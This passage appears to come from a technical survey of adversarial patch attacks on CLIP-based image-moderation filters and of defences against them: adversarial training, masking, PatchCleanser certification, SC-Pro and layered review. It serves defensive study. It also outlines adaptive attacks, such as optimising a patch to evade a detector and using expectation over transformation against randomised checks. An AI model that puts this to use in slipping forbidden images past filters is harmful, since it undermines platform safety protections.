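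Huang and colleagues tested FARE and TeCoA encoders, both trained with a limit of 2, against universal attacks built on other models. Full-image perturbations with a limit on each pixel lowered accuracy by only 13.4% for FARE and 6.6% for TeCoA. Their "patch" lowered it by 96.2% and 95.8%, almost the same as on ordinary encoders. However, they never fixed the patch's size, and it probably covered most of the picture, leaving too little for any encoder to recognise. The drops are therefore weak evidence that the defences failed.

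A third attack in the same test penalised the perturbation's total size but did not limit the change to individual pixels, so it could concentrate its changes in some places. FARE lost 58.3% of its accuracy and TeCoA lost 27.0%. This suggests that the protection weakens when the attack differs from those used in training, though here too the researchers penalised large changes without setting a maximum.

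The clearest evidence comes from the infrared patch that Hu and colleagues designed to stop CLIP from recognising people. Adversarial training reduced the patch's success rate on an infrared-adapted encoder from 94.33% to 15.33%, so the defence would have seemed to work if they had tested only that patch. But when they optimised a new patch against the retrained encoder, the success rate rose again to 78.00%.

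An obvious defence is to train the encoder on patched images. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a version of this for robot-control models. As in FARE, the encoder learns to embed a patched image close to where the original encoder embeds the clean one. Training also restarts the patch from scratch at regular intervals, so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern.

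### Finding and masking the patch

A patch has to exert a lot of influence from a small area, which might make it easier to detect. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) measures how strongly each image token affects the size of a vision-language model's internal activations, then masks the most influential tokens. This takes one forward and backward pass and no retraining. The paper studied perturbations that make a model follow hidden instructions, not patches aimed at a filter, but these attacks also depended on a small number of tokens.

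The paper leaves attackers who adapt to future work. Such an attacker could include the detector in the optimisation. If J(p) is the attack's usual score for patch p and D(p) is how suspicious the patch looks to the detector, the new objective is

maximise over p: J(p) − β · D(p)

where β sets how much weight to give to staying hidden. The attacker may have to accept a weaker patch, and only a test can show how much weaker.

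In moderation, masking the most influential part of a forbidden image may also hide the forbidden content itself, making the image look safe. A filter that masks suspicious regions should therefore check both the original and the masked copy, and block the image if it flags either.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences avoid the cycle of attack and counterattack by proving that no patch of a given kind can change the classifier's output. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one that works with any image classifier and doesn't need to find the patch. It places a mask over part of the image at 36 positions in turn, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is.

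The mask has to be larger than the patch to leave no gaps between positions. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k positions in each direction, the spacing s and mask width w are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and w = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 pixels and the mask is 64 pixels wide. The mask covers about 8% of the image to guard against a patch that covers 2%.

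If the classifier gives all 36 masked copies the same label, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority label and applies every mask again on top of the first. If all the doubly masked versions of a copy keep that copy's label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The certificate depends on one condition, which Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness:

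F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every pair of masks m₀ and m₁

In words, the classifier F must label the clean image x correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose this holds and somebody adds a patch. One of the first masks hides the patch completely, so F gives the correct label under every second mask. Any other first mask may leave part of the patch visible, but one of the second masks will cover it, and F will then give the correct label. Therefore no first mask can lead F to give a wrong label under every second mask.

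The guarantee covers attackers who know everything about the defence and the classifier, and who can put any pixels in the patch and place it anywhere in the image. It assumes one square patch no larger than the operator's estimate. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that Xiang and colleagues could certify with a standalone vision transformer. The last two rows come from a sample of 500 images.

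| Patch assumed | Images certified |
|---|---|
| Square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| Square, 2% | 62.1% |
| Square, 3% | 59.0% |
| Square, 8% (64 × 64 pixels) | 46.1% |
| Square, 25% (112 × 112 pixels) | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

At the 2% setting, accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, less than one point below the undefended model. The proof doesn't apply to images that fail the condition, but those images aren't necessarily vulnerable. The 62.1% figure doesn't certify any particular upload, because checking the condition requires the clean image and its true label, and an operator doesn't have either for a new upload.

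The size assumption would matter in practice. Yan and colleagues' patch against the Stable Diffusion checker covered 6% of the picture, so a certificate for patches covering 2% wouldn't apply to it. A certificate for one compact square also wouldn't apply to the thin optimised frame that worked so well on CLIP in Iablochnikov and Rogachev's test. The guarantee doesn't cover full-image perturbations.

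Moderation could be easier to certify than ImageNet if it uses few categories. Xiang and colleagues certified 96.4% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image when there were only ten categories. But moderation could also be harder, because the forbidden part of a picture may be small enough for one of the masks to hide, and the image then fails the condition for certification.

Because its operator mainly wants to avoid missing forbidden images, a filter could also use a simpler rule that needs no second round and blocks an image whenever any of the 36 masked copies is flagged. If the filter would flag the clean image under each of the 36 masks, no patch of the assumed size can get that image through, because at least one mask always hides the patch. This rule causes more false alarms. If each copy of a safe image had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the filter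 would block 3.5% of safe images. The real figure would probably be lower, since copies of the same image tend to produce the same errors.

An older certified method, Minority Reports, similarly raises an alert when predictions on masked copies of an image differ, instead of trying to recover the right label. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, it could certify up to 74.3% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. They consider alerts a weakness because an attacker can trigger them at will. That would be serious for a driverless car, but a moderation system can send the image to a person. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's guarantee to classifiers that give an image several labels, as many moderation services do.

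### Checks made when an image arrives

Another approach is to test whether a filter's verdict survives small changes. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-Pro*, do this for image generators. Their software makes 16 versions of an image by slightly varying the generator's inputs, then runs the safety checker on each. With f(x_i) equal to 1 if the checker passes version i and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

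S = (1/16) · Σ_i f(x_i)

SC-Pro blocks the request unless S, the share of versions the checker passes, is above a threshold. If the checker passes 12 of the 16 versions, S is 0.75, so SC-Pro would block the request at a threshold of 0.8.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 when SC-Pro varied the generator's encoding of the input picture. The attack was MMA-Diffusion, which perturbs the whole input picture and changes the wording of the request. The ranges cover two ways of choosing the variations.

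| Checker | Harmless images passed: alone | With SC-Pro | Attacked images passed: alone | With SC-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 97.8% | 85.3–86.9% | 79.2% | 8.2–18.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 98.4% | 98.4% | 26.2% | 8.2–13.1% |
| Q16 | 99.5% | 88.5–91.8% | 68.9% | 45.9–52.5% |

The improvement is large for the Stable Diffusion checker, but the checker also blocks 13–15% of harmless images, up from about 2%. Around half of the attacked images still get past Q16.

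MMA-Diffusion is older than SC-Pro, so these figures don't show how well SC-Pro works against an attacker who knows about it. Park and colleagues argue that SC-Pro's random variations make it hard to defeat by repeated queries. But an attacker could include those variations in the optimisation by using expectation over transformation, a method designed to produce attacks that survive random variation.

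SC-Pro also needs a generator to rerun, so it can't check an uploaded photograph. The nearest equivalent would be to judge several slightly resized, cropped or shifted copies of the upload. This should catch fragile patches, such as the single-token ones that nearly stopped working after a shift of one pixel. It would be less effective against patches designed to withstand such changes.

Several recent defences work inside CLIP when it receives an image. The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates those that adapt the prompts to each image from those that need no training, such as CLIPure, which tries to clean the embedding. *TTP* (2025) adds padding around the image and measures how much the similarity scores shift. A characteristic shift indicates an attack, and the padding also helps return the model's attention to the right parts of the image.

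*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a defence that perturbs the incoming image to push its embedding away from where the attacker put it. The defence relies on the observation, also discussed in *FPT-Noise* (2025), that attacked images are unusually stable under small random noise. SC-Pro is based on the opposite assumption, that attacks break easily. Both can be true, because the stability is in CLIP's response to very faint noise, while SC-Pro relies on a checker's verdict on a regenerated picture. An operator still can't treat either stability or instability as a general sign of an attack.

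The counterattack helps less on encoders that have already had adversarial training, and it adds computation for every image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* also acknowledges that attackers who adapt can get around defences of this type, as earlier research on conventional models found. Its main results are for attacks that change pixel values across the whole image by at most 1 on the 255-point scale, which are very different from patches that make large changes to a small area.

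### Combining defences in a moderation system

No single defence covers every attack, so an operator could run several. It could pair filters with different encoders, such as R-CLIP_F and the LAION detector, and add a masking check against patches, since nobody has shown that either filter resists them.

Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image at its strongest setting, so a million images would take one processor about 187 hours, or eight processors about a day. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images against patches covering 2% of their area. Most users wouldn't notice either delay.

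At the error rates that Croce and colleagues measured, a million safe images a day would produce 18,000 false alarms from the LAION detector alone and 104,000 from the combination. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, the daily workload would rise from 50 hours to 289.

Platforms can save effort by reserving slow checks and human reviewers for images that a fast filter classifies with low confidence. This works for ordinary mistakes but poorly for optimised attacks like Zhang and colleagues', which made two commercial detectors give wrong answers with high confidence. Closer inspection should therefore also cover some images that the filter classifies with high confidence.

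Random checks are particularly effective against a universal patch. If reviewers look at 1% of the images that pass and an attacker posts 500 with the same patch, they have a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one. One is enough for the operator to start searching for the rest. The same 1% sample would almost always miss someone who posts a single image.

Moderation systems can also use account-level signals, such as an account's age and posting rate, to choose which images get the slower checks. A patch can't change these signals. But a new user who posts 50 holiday photographs in an afternoon can look a lot like a spammer, and holding those pictures for a human reviewer might delay them by hours, far longer than any of the automated checks would.
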